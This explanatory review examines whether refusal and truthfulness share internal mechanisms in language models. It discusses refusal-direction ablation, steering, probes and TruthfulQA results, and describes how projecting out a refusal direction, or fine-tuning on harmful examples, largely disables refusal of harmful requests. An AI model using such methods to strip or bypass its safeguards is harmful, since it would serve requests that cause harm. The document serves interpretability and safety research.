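# Shared internal machinery between refusal and truthfulness in language models

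## What would it mean for refusal and truthfulness to share machinery?

Large language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before releasing a model as a chat assistant, developers train it further to follow instructions, refuse requests whose answers would do harm, and avoid stating falsehoods. Researchers have mostly studied refusal and truthfulness separately, with different data and tests, and one could reasonably expect the two to be largely unrelated inside the model.

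A 2024 experiment gave reason to doubt that refusal and truthfulness are separate. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues weakened refusal in a range of open chat models and then tested them on standard benchmarks. Scores on general knowledge, science and school arithmetic changed little in nearly every model. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular false answers, consistently fell, even though the intervention wasn't aimed at truthfulness. Models often give such answers without any intervention. *TruthfulQA* (2021) compared the largest model from each of four families and found that, on more than 80% of the questions, at least two of the four gave a false and informative answer.

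Several explanations could account for the drop. The model may use some of the same internal parts to refuse a dangerous request and to avoid repeating a popular falsehood. Or, as Arditi and colleagues suspected, the test may contain many questions close to those models refuse anyway, such as questions about conspiracies and stereotypes. Or the intervention may have done a little damage everywhere, and this test was the most sensitive to it. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what two behaviours could share inside a model, and what "share" means.

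### Activations, directions and the tools for studying them

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list using the tokens that came before. The list at a given layer is the token's activation. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers, and each of its activations holds 2,560 numbers. Because of these revisions, an activation can reflect a word's context as well as the word itself. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example "The world is flat." No word in that sentence is false by itself, so a model can represent the falsehood only after its layers have combined the words.

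An activation is also a point in a space with 2,560 dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. The classic illustration comes from older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". To find a direction, researchers collect two sets of prompts that differ in the property, average the activations on each set, and subtract one average from the other:

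r = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it)

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's mean activation on prompts it should refuse and its mean activation on prompts it should answer. A truth direction separates activations on true statements from those on false ones. In each case, the two sets should otherwise match, because subtraction removes only what they have in common, and any other difference stays in the result. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) therefore pairs questions such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist.

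Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction mediates refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it largely stops the models from declining harmful requests, and adding more of it makes them decline harmless ones. They also warn that the name "refusal direction" describes only the direction's effect. The direction could represent harm, danger, or something with no simple name.

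Later work found more complicated structure than a single line. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found cones in which each direction controls refusal. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the directions for "is true" and "is false" across 16 models and found that they are not exact opposites, as they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of one line. Braun's summary of the wider debate seems fair: models almost certainly don't encode every property as a neat direction, but some properties come close enough for the idea to be useful.

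A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deception on pairs in which an assistant begins the same true sentence ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as"), once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to deceive. The probe is given only the activations on that sentence, so if it can tell the two cases apart, the difference must be present in those activations.

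A model can contain a direction without using it. Steering tests for use by adding or subtracting the direction while the model runs. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to a model asked for three health benefits of yoga, it declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous, so more refusal does not always mean more truth. Ablation removes a direction or a component to see what depends on it. If a model could no longer name capital cities after a researcher ablated one component, that component would have had some part in naming them.

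Attention heads and the features found by sparse autoencoders both matter for refusal and truth. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. In one small model, the heads that contribute most to the refusal direction at the end of a prompt normally draw on the harmful request. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a few active features from a very large set, many of them interpretable. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare many kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. They found a core of features that recur across the kinds and others specific to a topic or tone.

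### One question, several answers

"Truthfulness" and "refusal" each cover more than one behaviour, so experiments that measure different behaviours can seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether two medicines are safe together and adds that she is fairly sure they are, but the combination is dangerous.

| Answer | Circumstances | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| "No, the combination is dangerous." | The model represents it as dangerous | Truthful and honest |
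| "Yes, they are safe together." | The model has the facts wrong | Honest but untruthful |
| "Yes, they are safe together." | The model represents the danger, but its instructions favour a sale | Dishonest and untruthful |
| "Yes, you're right." | Without the user's opinion the model would have said no | Sycophantic |
| "No, and I'm 90% sure." | About nine in ten answers at that confidence are right | Calibrated |
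| "I don't know how these two interact." | The model lacks the knowledge | Knowledge refusal, or epistemic abstention |
| "I can't advise on combining medicines." | The model treats an answer as harmful or against policy | Safety refusal |

An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the model itself represents as true. Most benchmarks measure only truthfulness. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty by eliciting a model's belief in neutral conditions, then pressuring the model to say something else and checking for a contradiction. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest. An intervention could therefore improve either truthfulness or honesty without changing the other.

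Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, so agreement alone doesn't show it. In Bajwa and Poesio's data, a professor says that Bishkek is in Germany and the sycophantic reply agrees, but the candid replies also include many that agree with the user because the user was right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that steering can raise or lower each of sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattering praise with little effect on the other two. Calibration differs from all of these because it is a property of a large set of answers rather than of any single answer.

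The two refusals are the easiest pair to confuse because their wording may be nearly identical. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 sets of matched prompts to separate them. One template asks how to find a certain person's phone number. The model should decline for lack of knowledge if the person is invented, and because an answer would do harm if the person is real and the number is private. Each prompt also has an answerable version, so the topic and wording stay almost fixed while the reason for refusing changes.

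A refusal of either type can also be scored as truthful, because a model that declines to answer has said nothing false. The original TruthfulQA therefore scores truthfulness and informativeness separately. Other versions don't let the model decline. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the benchmark as a choice between a true statement and a plausible false one. A model that becomes less inclined to refuse could lose truthfulness points on the original version simply because it answers more questions and gets some wrong, whereas in the forced choice it loses points only by picking the false statement.

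### Three senses of sharing

Refusal and truthfulness might share machinery in the sense that their directions overlap. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. A researcher can compute the cosine from stored activations without changing the model.

Refusal and truthfulness might also share machinery in the sense that intervening on one changes the other. Siu and colleagues call this entanglement. They measure it by steering a model towards one goal and calculating the root mean square change in its scores on the behaviours they did not target. Braun uses the same word for directions that are not at right angles, but the behavioural meaning is more useful because it separates an observed side effect from one possible cause. For example, Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B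 which actress plays a character who does not exist, and the model could not recall such a character. After they subtracted the direction for safety refusal, it named an invented actress.

The two behaviours might instead depend on the same attention head or set of features, or on an earlier step that feeds into both. In the case of the two medicines, a model might first detect that the topic is medical and the stakes are high, which could make it more likely to decline and also more careful about the facts.

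These three can hold or fail in any combination, and examples of most combinations already exist.

Two directions can overlap without being entangled. If later layers never read the component the directions share, changing it does nothing. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found something similar with single directions. Probes on the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps, classified sycophancy accurately, but steering with the directions they had learned often failed to change behaviour. Overlap can also come from the prompts. If the harmful prompts are blunt commands and the harmless ones are everyday requests, the difference of means contains bluntness as well as harm. A second direction with the same flaw will overlap with the first for reasons unrelated to refusal. Itai and colleagues built their matched pairs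 to avoid this, and directions from those pairs steered the model more strongly than directions from unmatched collections.

Entanglement can also occur without much overlap. Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, with several pairs close to right angles, yet steering along any of the 11 raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in almost the same way. Directions at right angles in one layer can still affect each other in later layers. A side effect can also occur without any shared component. Braun notes that strong steering degrades a model's text generally, and a model that writes worse will probably score worse on a test of truthfulness. Itai and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their steering with random directions of equal strength, which produced no systematic change in refusals. Siu and colleagues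 measured entanglement across 18 datasets but explicitly make no causal claim about why it occurs.

A common cause can exist without either of the others. One attention head can write to two orthogonal directions, and early detection of danger can start two later processes that don't interact. Removing one of those processes would leave the other intact, so only an intervention on the common part would show the connection.

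Another reason to keep the senses apart is that cosine similarity is symmetric but the effects of steering often are not, and no single symmetric number can account for an effect that runs mostly one way. When Itai and colleagues steered along a direction for ambiguous questions, knowledge refusals changed but safety refusals did not. When they steered along the direction for safety refusal, both other kinds of abstention changed.

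### How much one direction takes out of another

The geometry is simple enough to do by hand, and it corrects two easy mistakes about what a cosine implies. Let t be a truth direction and v a refusal direction, both scaled to length 1. Their cosine is then the dot product v·t (multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results). The part of t that lies along v is (v·t)v. Projecting out v, which means taking that part away, leaves

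t − (v·t)v

The squared length of what is left is 1 − 2(v·t)² + (v·t)² = 1 − (v·t)², so its length is √(1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between v and t.

For example, in two dimensions, let v be (1, 0) and let the truth direction t be (0.19, 0.98), so that their cosine is 0.19. Projecting out v leaves (0, 0.98), which has about 98% of t's original length. If t is (0.75, 0.66) instead, the cosine is 0.75 and about 66% of the length remains.

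Both cosines come from real comparisons of knowledge refusal with safety refusal, not of truth with refusal. Itai and colleagues found a cosine of 0.19 in Qwen3-4B between the directions that steered each behaviour most effectively. Son and colleagues found values between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models, including 0.75 in one. The results conflict less than they appear to, because Son and colleagues report the cosine at the layer where the two directions agree best, while Itai and colleagues compare directions from two different layers. The models and prompts also differ.

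A cosine of 0.19 is far above chance but still small. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have a cosine of typical size 1/√d, which is about 0.02 for 2,560 dimensions, and Itai and colleagues measured the same value with random vectors. A cosine of 0.19 is more than nine times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, removing the component that the two directions share shortens the vector by only 2%. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, even a small overlap can be far above chance.

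Random vectors are also a weak baseline. In the same model, the directions for ambiguous questions and for safety refusal have a cosine of 0.09, which is again well above chance, although the two have no obvious connection. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe and a difference of means gave two estimates of the same refusal direction at the same layer, with a cosine of only 0.46 between them. If estimates of one behaviour's direction can differ that much, a modest cosine between the directions for two behaviours is weak evidence that the behaviours are separate. Researchers also interpret similar cosines differently. Itai and colleagues take 0.19 as a sign of a common component, while Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, describe a persona direction with a cosine of −0.18 to refusal as approximately at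 right angles to it. Yet they found that steering along the persona direction strongly changed how often the model refused.

The other mistake is to read "98% survives" as "truthfulness is 98% intact". The figure describes the direction t. What happens to a particular activation x depends also on how far x extends along v. The reading of truth in x is t·x, and after projecting v out of x it becomes

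t·x − (v·t)(v·x)

If the truth reading is 2 and the refusal reading v·x is 10, a cosine of only 0.19 is enough for the projection to reduce the truth reading to 0.1. If the refusal reading were zero, the truth reading would not change, even at a cosine of 0.75. The same small overlap can therefore matter a lot on prompts that strongly engage refusal and hardly at all on others. This is one way the projection could lower scores on a test full of conspiracies and stereotypes but not on school arithmetic. If v·t is exactly zero, the formula gives no change for any prompt, but only in the layer where the projection takes place.

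## How much truthfulness is lost when refusal is weakened?

Removing the refusal direction lowered the TruthfulQA scores of all 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested. The table gives the scores for the largest model in each of the five families, along with the changes on MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems).

| Model | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | Change | MMLU change | ARC change | GSM8K change |
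|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47.1 | 44.7 | −2.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Yi 34B | 55.4 | 51.9 | −3.5 | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.8 | 51.8 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.8 | 59.5 | −2.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 72B | 56.4 | 55.0 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

For these TruthfulQA scores, the model rates a list of true and false answers to each question instead of writing its own. Its score is the share of probability that it gives to the true ones. The model can't decline in this format, so a greater readiness to answer can't explain the fall.

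TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models. A one-point fall on 817 questions could easily be noise in a single model, but if each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all 13 would fall only about once in 8,000 tries. The real odds are less extreme because models from the same family resemble each other, but chance is still a poor explanation. The average fall across the 13 models was 3.2 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.5 on MMLU, 0.3 on ARC and 0.8 on GSM8K. The main exception is Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points in arithmetic and only 3.7 on TruthfulQA, so general damage would explain its results just as well.

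### Replications

Wollschläger and colleagues later repeated the measurement on seven newer models, and *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) repeated it on two.

| Source | Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | −8.0 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | −8.3 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | −4.1 |
| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | −3.6 |
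| | Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | −3.0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | −4.4 |
| | Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | −7.5 |
| Kabir and Tiganj | Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.9 | 60.2 | −2.7 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0 | 50.8 | −4.2 |

That makes 22 comparisons on 20 different models, and the score fell in every one. The size of the fall is much less stable than its sign. Qwen 2.5 7B appears twice in the table with nearly the same starting score, yet it lost 4.4 points in one experiment and 2.7 in the other. The loss therefore depends on exactly which direction the researchers remove, as well as on the model. (A direction that Wollschläger and colleagues optimised to limit side effects lost about 40% less.)

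In all five of Arditi and colleagues' model families, the larger models lost less truthfulness. In Qwen, for example, the fall shrinks from 4.6 points in the smallest model to 1.4 in the largest. The replications don't show the same pattern. In the Qwen 2.5 family the largest model lost the most, and the two Gemma 2 models lost about the same. These results weaken any suggestion that larger models keep refusal and truthfulness further apart.

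The claim that other abilities survive does not always hold either. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and included harder tests such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Removing the refusal direction lowered scores in all but two of its comparisons, typically by 5–30% in relative terms. On TruthfulQA, a drop of 3 points from a score of 55 would be a relative loss of about 5%, so it would not stand out in those models.

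The TruthfulQA tables above don't show whether removing a random direction would also lower the score, and that control would help a lot. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports it for MMLU in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction changed the scores by between −2.1 and +0.7 points, and removing a random direction changed them by between −0.6 and +0.5. So removing one direction out of thousands does little harm, at least to exam knowledge. A random direction seems unlikely to lower TruthfulQA by 8 points while barely changing MMLU, but running the control on TruthfulQA would take little compute and would settle the question.

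Weakening refusal by fine-tuning, rather than by removing a direction, also lowers TruthfulQA scores. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmful examples, and the TruthfulQA score fell as the number of examples rose. The models' average scores on six general tests changed by at most one point, except for one model, whose average rose by 2.6. Arditi and colleagues cite this as an earlier observation of the same effect.

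Fine-tuning is weaker evidence, however, because it also teaches a model whatever the examples contain. A model trained on dubious answers may learn to give them, whether or not refusal is involved. Fine-tuning can also do broad damage to abilities other than truthfulness. In Kabir and Tiganj's experiment, it lowered TruthfulQA scores to 45.9 in Qwen and 41.4 in Llama, but it also lowered Llama's arithmetic score from 76.9 to 2.4.

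The third method, reinforcement learning, is more informative. It left Qwen's general abilities almost intact and lowered its TruthfulQA score by 2.9 points, close to the 2.7 points lost by removing the refusal direction. This suggests that truthfulness falls however refusal is weakened, not only when a direction is projected out. In Llama, though, reinforcement learning lowered TruthfulQA by 10.0 points and also reduced several other scores, so the close match in Qwen may be partly luck.

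### Questions close to refusal

Arditi and colleagues suspect that the fall comes from questions close to topics that chat models are trained to refuse. This training probably shapes a model's answers on those topics even when the model doesn't refuse, so a model without the training would answer differently.

Their example is the question of why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B rejects the premise and points out that there is no conclusive evidence for alien ships. The edited model (the same model without its refusal direction) calls this "the eternal question", grants that there is no definitive proof, and lists reasons why a government might keep quiet, such as fear of panic. Very little of that answer is false, but the edited model no longer objects to the premise.

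Another of their transcripts, however, shows that a model can lose its refusals and still correct a falsehood, even on a conspiracy theory. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama 3 70B replies that it is happy to help, but then writes that no such evidence exists and gives the evidence for a round Earth.

If the explanation is right, scores on tests of other sensitive topics should fall too. Kabir and Tiganj's results give it partial support. The edited Qwen's worst result was on ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful statements about groups of people, where it fell from 83.4 to 68.4, more than five times its loss on TruthfulQA. But Llama lost only 1.9 points on ToxiGen, compared with 4.2 on TruthfulQA. A breakdown of the TruthfulQA scores by category would be a more direct test, since the losses should be concentrated in conspiracies and stereotypes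 and close to zero in questions about, say, nursery rhymes, but Arditi and colleagues report only the total.

### Could the test itself be at fault?

TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format has known weaknesses, and a fall in the score might reflect one of them. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% with the questions hidden. One trick is to look for the option that is unlike the others. In an item about staring at your reflection in a lake, two wrong options have you falling into the lake and a third has you drowning. These three are similar and only one option can be correct, so all three can be ruled out.

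The answers repeat each other because the benchmark's creators wrote many of them as paraphrases to help grade free-form responses, then reused them in the multiple-choice version. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) responded to Turner in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* by releasing a version with one true and one false option per question, so no option can stand out from a group of paraphrases. They chose false options that express the misconception each question is about, and matched the two options in length and format where they could.

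Lin, Chua and Evans also checked whether models had been using the trick. If the extra options gave useful hints, capable models should do better with more options, but nearly all models did better with two. The check is not very strong, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and much less often with five or six. Still, models ranked similarly on both versions, and they concluded that older results are probably valid.

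The odd-one-out trick works only if the model sees all the options at once. In the scoring that Arditi and colleagues used, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. This is a better reason to set the trick aside when explaining the fall in truthfulness scores after refusal is weakened. Even a flawed test also gives a fair comparison of a model before and after an edit, unless the edit changes how much the model benefits from the flaw.

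A bias towards certain kinds of wording is harder to dismiss. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that style helps identify the true answer even in the two-option version. A simple classifier that uses six surface features, such as word count, hedging and negation, picks the true answer 68.9% of the time without using the question. Negation is the strongest cue. A quarter of the true answers open with a word such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones.

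Refusing a request and correcting a misconception both go against the user, often from the first word. An edit that weakens "No, I can't help with that" could plausibly also weaken "No, that's a myth". The edited model would then score lower on questions whose true answer begins with "No", even if the edit hadn't changed how it handles truth. This would still be a real loss of truthfulness, since users would get more false answers, but the cause would be a reluctance to contradict them.

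*Judging by the Cover* provides two question sets that can help test whether an edit makes a model less truthful or only changes the style of answer it prefers. The first is a cleaned set of 476 question pairs on which the style classifier does little better than chance (52.2%). The second has 131 questions with the cues reversed, so the false answer sounds cautious and negative. An edit that only made a model averse to negative answers should raise its score on the reversed questions, while one that made it more likely to accept falsehoods in general should lower its score there as well.

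### Lost knowledge or changed answers?

A lower truthfulness score doesn't show whether a model has lost the correct information or has become less likely to state it. In a post submitted to an online research forum in July 2026, experimenters tried to separate the two by measuring both on the same questions. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text written or edited by a language model. That rule doesn't concern the data, but the post has less standing than the papers above, and the experimenters edited each model only once. The post deserves attention mainly because it examines what the drop in score consists of in more detail than any of those papers.

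The experimenters used 790 questions in the two-option form and four models: a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, Yi 1.5 9B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and they recorded how often the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. If the edit had erased knowledge, the probe's accuracy should fall along with the model's, whereas the probe should stay accurate if the edit had changed only the model's answers.

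In Qwen, the probe's accuracy went from 0.873 to 0.867, a difference well within chance. The rate of choosing the true answer fell from 0.499 to 0.463, a statistically significant drop of about 28 questions out of 790. Llama showed the same pattern more weakly, with a significant loss under three of the four scoring methods. Yi and Gemma showed no significant loss under any of them.

The experimenters also checked whether the edited models simply preferred fluent text. On this benchmark the false answer is often the catchier one. People have heard that swallowed gum takes seven years to digest, whereas the truth, that it passes through the digestive system, is flat by comparison. To control for this, they defined a truth margin for each question:

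margin = (log-probability of the true answer per token) − (log-probability of the false answer per token)

If the margin on the gum question falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the model still prefers the truth, but less strongly. They then fitted the change in margin to three differences between the false and the true answer:

change in margin = b₀ + b₁(fluency) + b₂(word frequency) + b₃(length) + error

The constant b₀ is the change that remains for two answers that match on all three features. If a preference for fluent text explained the loss, b₀ would be close to zero. In Qwen the average change was −0.113 and b₀ was −0.120, and in Llama they were −0.082 and −0.083, so controlling for the features did not reduce the loss. For two answers of ten tokens each, a shift of 0.113 per token cuts the odds of the true answer relative to the false one by a factor of about three. The three features together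 explained at most 3% of the variation between questions. But none of them captures whether an answer opens with "No", so the control does not test whether a reluctance to contradict explains the loss.

### Free answers

People rarely ask a chat model to choose between two sentences, so the experimenters had Qwen, Llama and Gemma answer the same 790 questions in their own words. The experimenters wrote down their predictions and analysis plan beforehand. A language model judged whether each answer asserted anything false, without being told which version had written it. An answer counted as false only if a second, stronger judge also marked it false.

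| Model | Answers with a falsehood, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma | 31.5% | 30.8% |

In Qwen, 115 answers changed from truthful to false and 20 from false to truthful. The rise in false answers was smaller in Llama but also well beyond chance. Gemma, the control, showed no loss of truthfulness here or in the two-option test. This is evidence against the idea that edited models generally write worse or that the judge marks them more harshly.

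The judge's agreement with human labels on a sample was fairly modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The two judges also came from the same model family and may make the same mistakes. The absolute percentages are therefore rough, but the comparison between versions is more reliable because the same judge marked both without being told which was which.

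The larger effect in free answers doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss of the truthfulness that the two-option test measures. A free-text answer can fail because of one invented detail, and the post attributes much of Qwen's rise to such details in otherwise correct answers. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original Qwen replied that the tune has no recorded composer, while the edited version confidently named somebody. A model that admits ignorance less often will also do worse on this measure, even if it never chooses a false statement over a true one. Measuring the share of questions that each version tried to answer would show how much of the rise comes from fewer admissions of ignorance. The nursery rhyme question is also far from anything a model would refuse, so similarity to refusal topics can't be the whole explanation.

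Wollschläger and colleagues found a loss of 8.3 points in Gemma 2 9B, the largest of any model, but the post found no loss in the same model. The experimenters suggest that the older figure may reflect the weakness of the multiple-choice format. That explanation is unconvincing if Wollschläger and colleagues scored each answer separately, as is usual, because the odd-one-out trick requires the answers to be shown together. A difference between the two edits seems more likely, given how much two edits of Qwen 2.5 7B differed. The post tested only one edit per model, so it can't show whether Gemma would also avoid the loss under other edits.

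### Why a check on ordinary outputs misses the loss

Researchers who edit a model usually want to confirm that it still behaves normally, and a common check is to compare its outputs before and after on ordinary, harmless prompts. At each step a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the original model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the edited one gives it qᵢ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

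KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This measure is zero when the two versions agree exactly and grows as they differ more. The edited Qwen's free answers contained falsehoods on 12 more questions in every hundred, even though its average on this measure over ordinary prompts was 0.034, which most people would take as a sign that the edit had done no harm.

The choice of prompts accounts for part of the discrepancy. Few everyday requests are likely to elicit a popular falsehood. If one prompt in a hundred is, and the edit changes the output on that prompt ten times as much as on the others, the average change rises by only 9%.

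The measure could also miss the loss on the TruthfulQA questions themselves. Qwen chose the true answer about half the time before the edit, so many of its choices were probably close, and a close choice takes little to overturn. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.55 and the false one 0.45, and an edit swaps the two numbers. The preferred answer is now false, but

KL = 0.55 log(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 log(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.020

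which is lower than the average on ordinary prompts. KL divergence measures how far probability has moved. Whether it has moved across the line between a true answer and a false one makes no difference to it. The experimenters argued this point from the closeness of the choices and did not measure KL divergence on the TruthfulQA questions.

Some checks also compare only the first token of each reply, so they would miss an invented composer later in the sentence. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found more generally that a small change in the first token did not guarantee a small loss of ability.

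Real measurements from Arditi and colleagues also show that the average change in a model's outputs is a poor guide to how much truthfulness it loses. They report the average output change on harmless prompts and the TruthfulQA scores for each of their 13 models, and the correlation between that change and the fall on TruthfulQA is only about 0.2. Yi 6B had the largest fall, 5.9 points, though its outputs changed less than average. It even became very slightly better at predicting web text (its average error went from 2.019 to 2.017). An average over ordinary text can rule out gross damage, but it can't replace a direct test of truthfulness.

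### What "knowing but not saying" would require

The evidence so far suggests that weakening refusal changes what models are willing to assert, rather than removing knowledge. MMLU consists largely of factual questions, and scores on it hardly changed in the same models that lost points on TruthfulQA. The main difference is that TruthfulQA sets each fact against a well-known falsehood. If the edit had deleted facts, it is hard to see why it would delete only those with a well-known false alternative. The steady probe results in the July experiment also fit this explanation, as does the broader finding that training a model purely for helpfulness changes more than its refusals.

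The probe result is weaker evidence than it first appears, though, because a model may not use information that a probe can read. Before the edit, a probe on Qwen's activations reached 87% accuracy while the model itself chose correctly half the time, so the edit only slightly widened an already large gap. The probe may also have learned style along with truth. Six surface features are enough to reach 68.9% on these questions, and an edit that didn't change how the model represents a feature such as "begins with No" would preserve the accuracy the probe gets from it. Stable probe accuracy on the cleaned questions would be much better evidence that the model's knowledge is intact.

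"Willingness to assert" may cover more than one tendency. Preferring a popular falsehood to an available truth is different from supplying an answer where the model has none. Kabir and Tiganj measured the second with questions about things that don't exist, where there is no knowledge to lose. With its refusal direction removed, Qwen went along with the invented thing 75.5% of the time, up from 60.8%. Llama did so 12.5% of the time, slightly down from 16.0%, even though it had lost more than Qwen on TruthfulQA. They tested only one edit of each model, so the small fall in Llama may mean nothing. But a single general readiness to say false things should have raised both kinds of error in both models, and in Llama only the first rose. To avoid inventing an answer, a model needs some internal sign that it has nothing to recall, and that sign could survive the loss of refusal in one model and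 not in another.

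## How does a model decide that it does not know, and is that the same as low confidence?

Researchers have found internal signs of missing knowledge in several models, and in one commercial model they have traced how such a sign leads to a knowledge refusal. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied that model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable stand-in for the model from 30 million features and graphed how these features raise or lower one another on a given prompt. They then checked the graph by turning features up or down in the model itself.

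### Declining by default

Their main example is a question about Michael Batkin, a name Haiku doesn't recognise. When Haiku simply continues a text, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The guess is reasonable, since such a sentence almost always continues with a sport. But when a user asks which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. The graph for this reply, together with one for the same question about Michael Jordan, suggests the following steps:

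1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. These are active whenever the assistant questions a premise or declares that it has too little information, so the model starts out inclined to decline.
2. The name "Michael Batkin" activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but they are too weak to prevail.
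4. The name "Michael Jordan" instead activates features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

The interventions mostly fit this account. When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

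The circuit also explains one way a model makes things up. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. His name weakly activated several known-entity features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his. Turning the known-entity features down far enough made Haiku decline. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, none of the known-entity features were active, and Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

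In the Karpathy case, the features respond to the person's name, but the question is about his papers. Recognizing a name is different from knowing a particular fact about the person, and both are different from being confident in a particular answer. Lindsey and colleagues didn't report what probability Haiku assigned to the ImageNet title compared with other titles, so we can't tell from this example whether Haiku's confidence was low but had no effect on its answer.

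The account is also incomplete. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

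### Recognising a name

Earlier work on open models used many more examples. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then scored each feature of a sparse autoencoder by how well it separated the two groups:

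separation = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

They reversed the subtraction to find features that mark unknown entities. To find features that work for any type of entity, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. A feature that scored 0.8 on players but 0.1 on songs would count as 0.1.

The best features were in the middle layers, and they are quite sensitive to small changes in a name. *12 Angry Men* activates the feature for known entities, while "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" (as a Beatles song) and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activate the one for unknown entities.

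Steering showed that the chat model uses these features when it declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined almost all of them when they turned up the unknown-entity feature, and far fewer when they removed that feature's direction. Turning up the known-entity feature had only a slight effect. The results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, so they existed before the model learned to decline questions about things it doesn't know. Chat training seems to have connected refusals to them.

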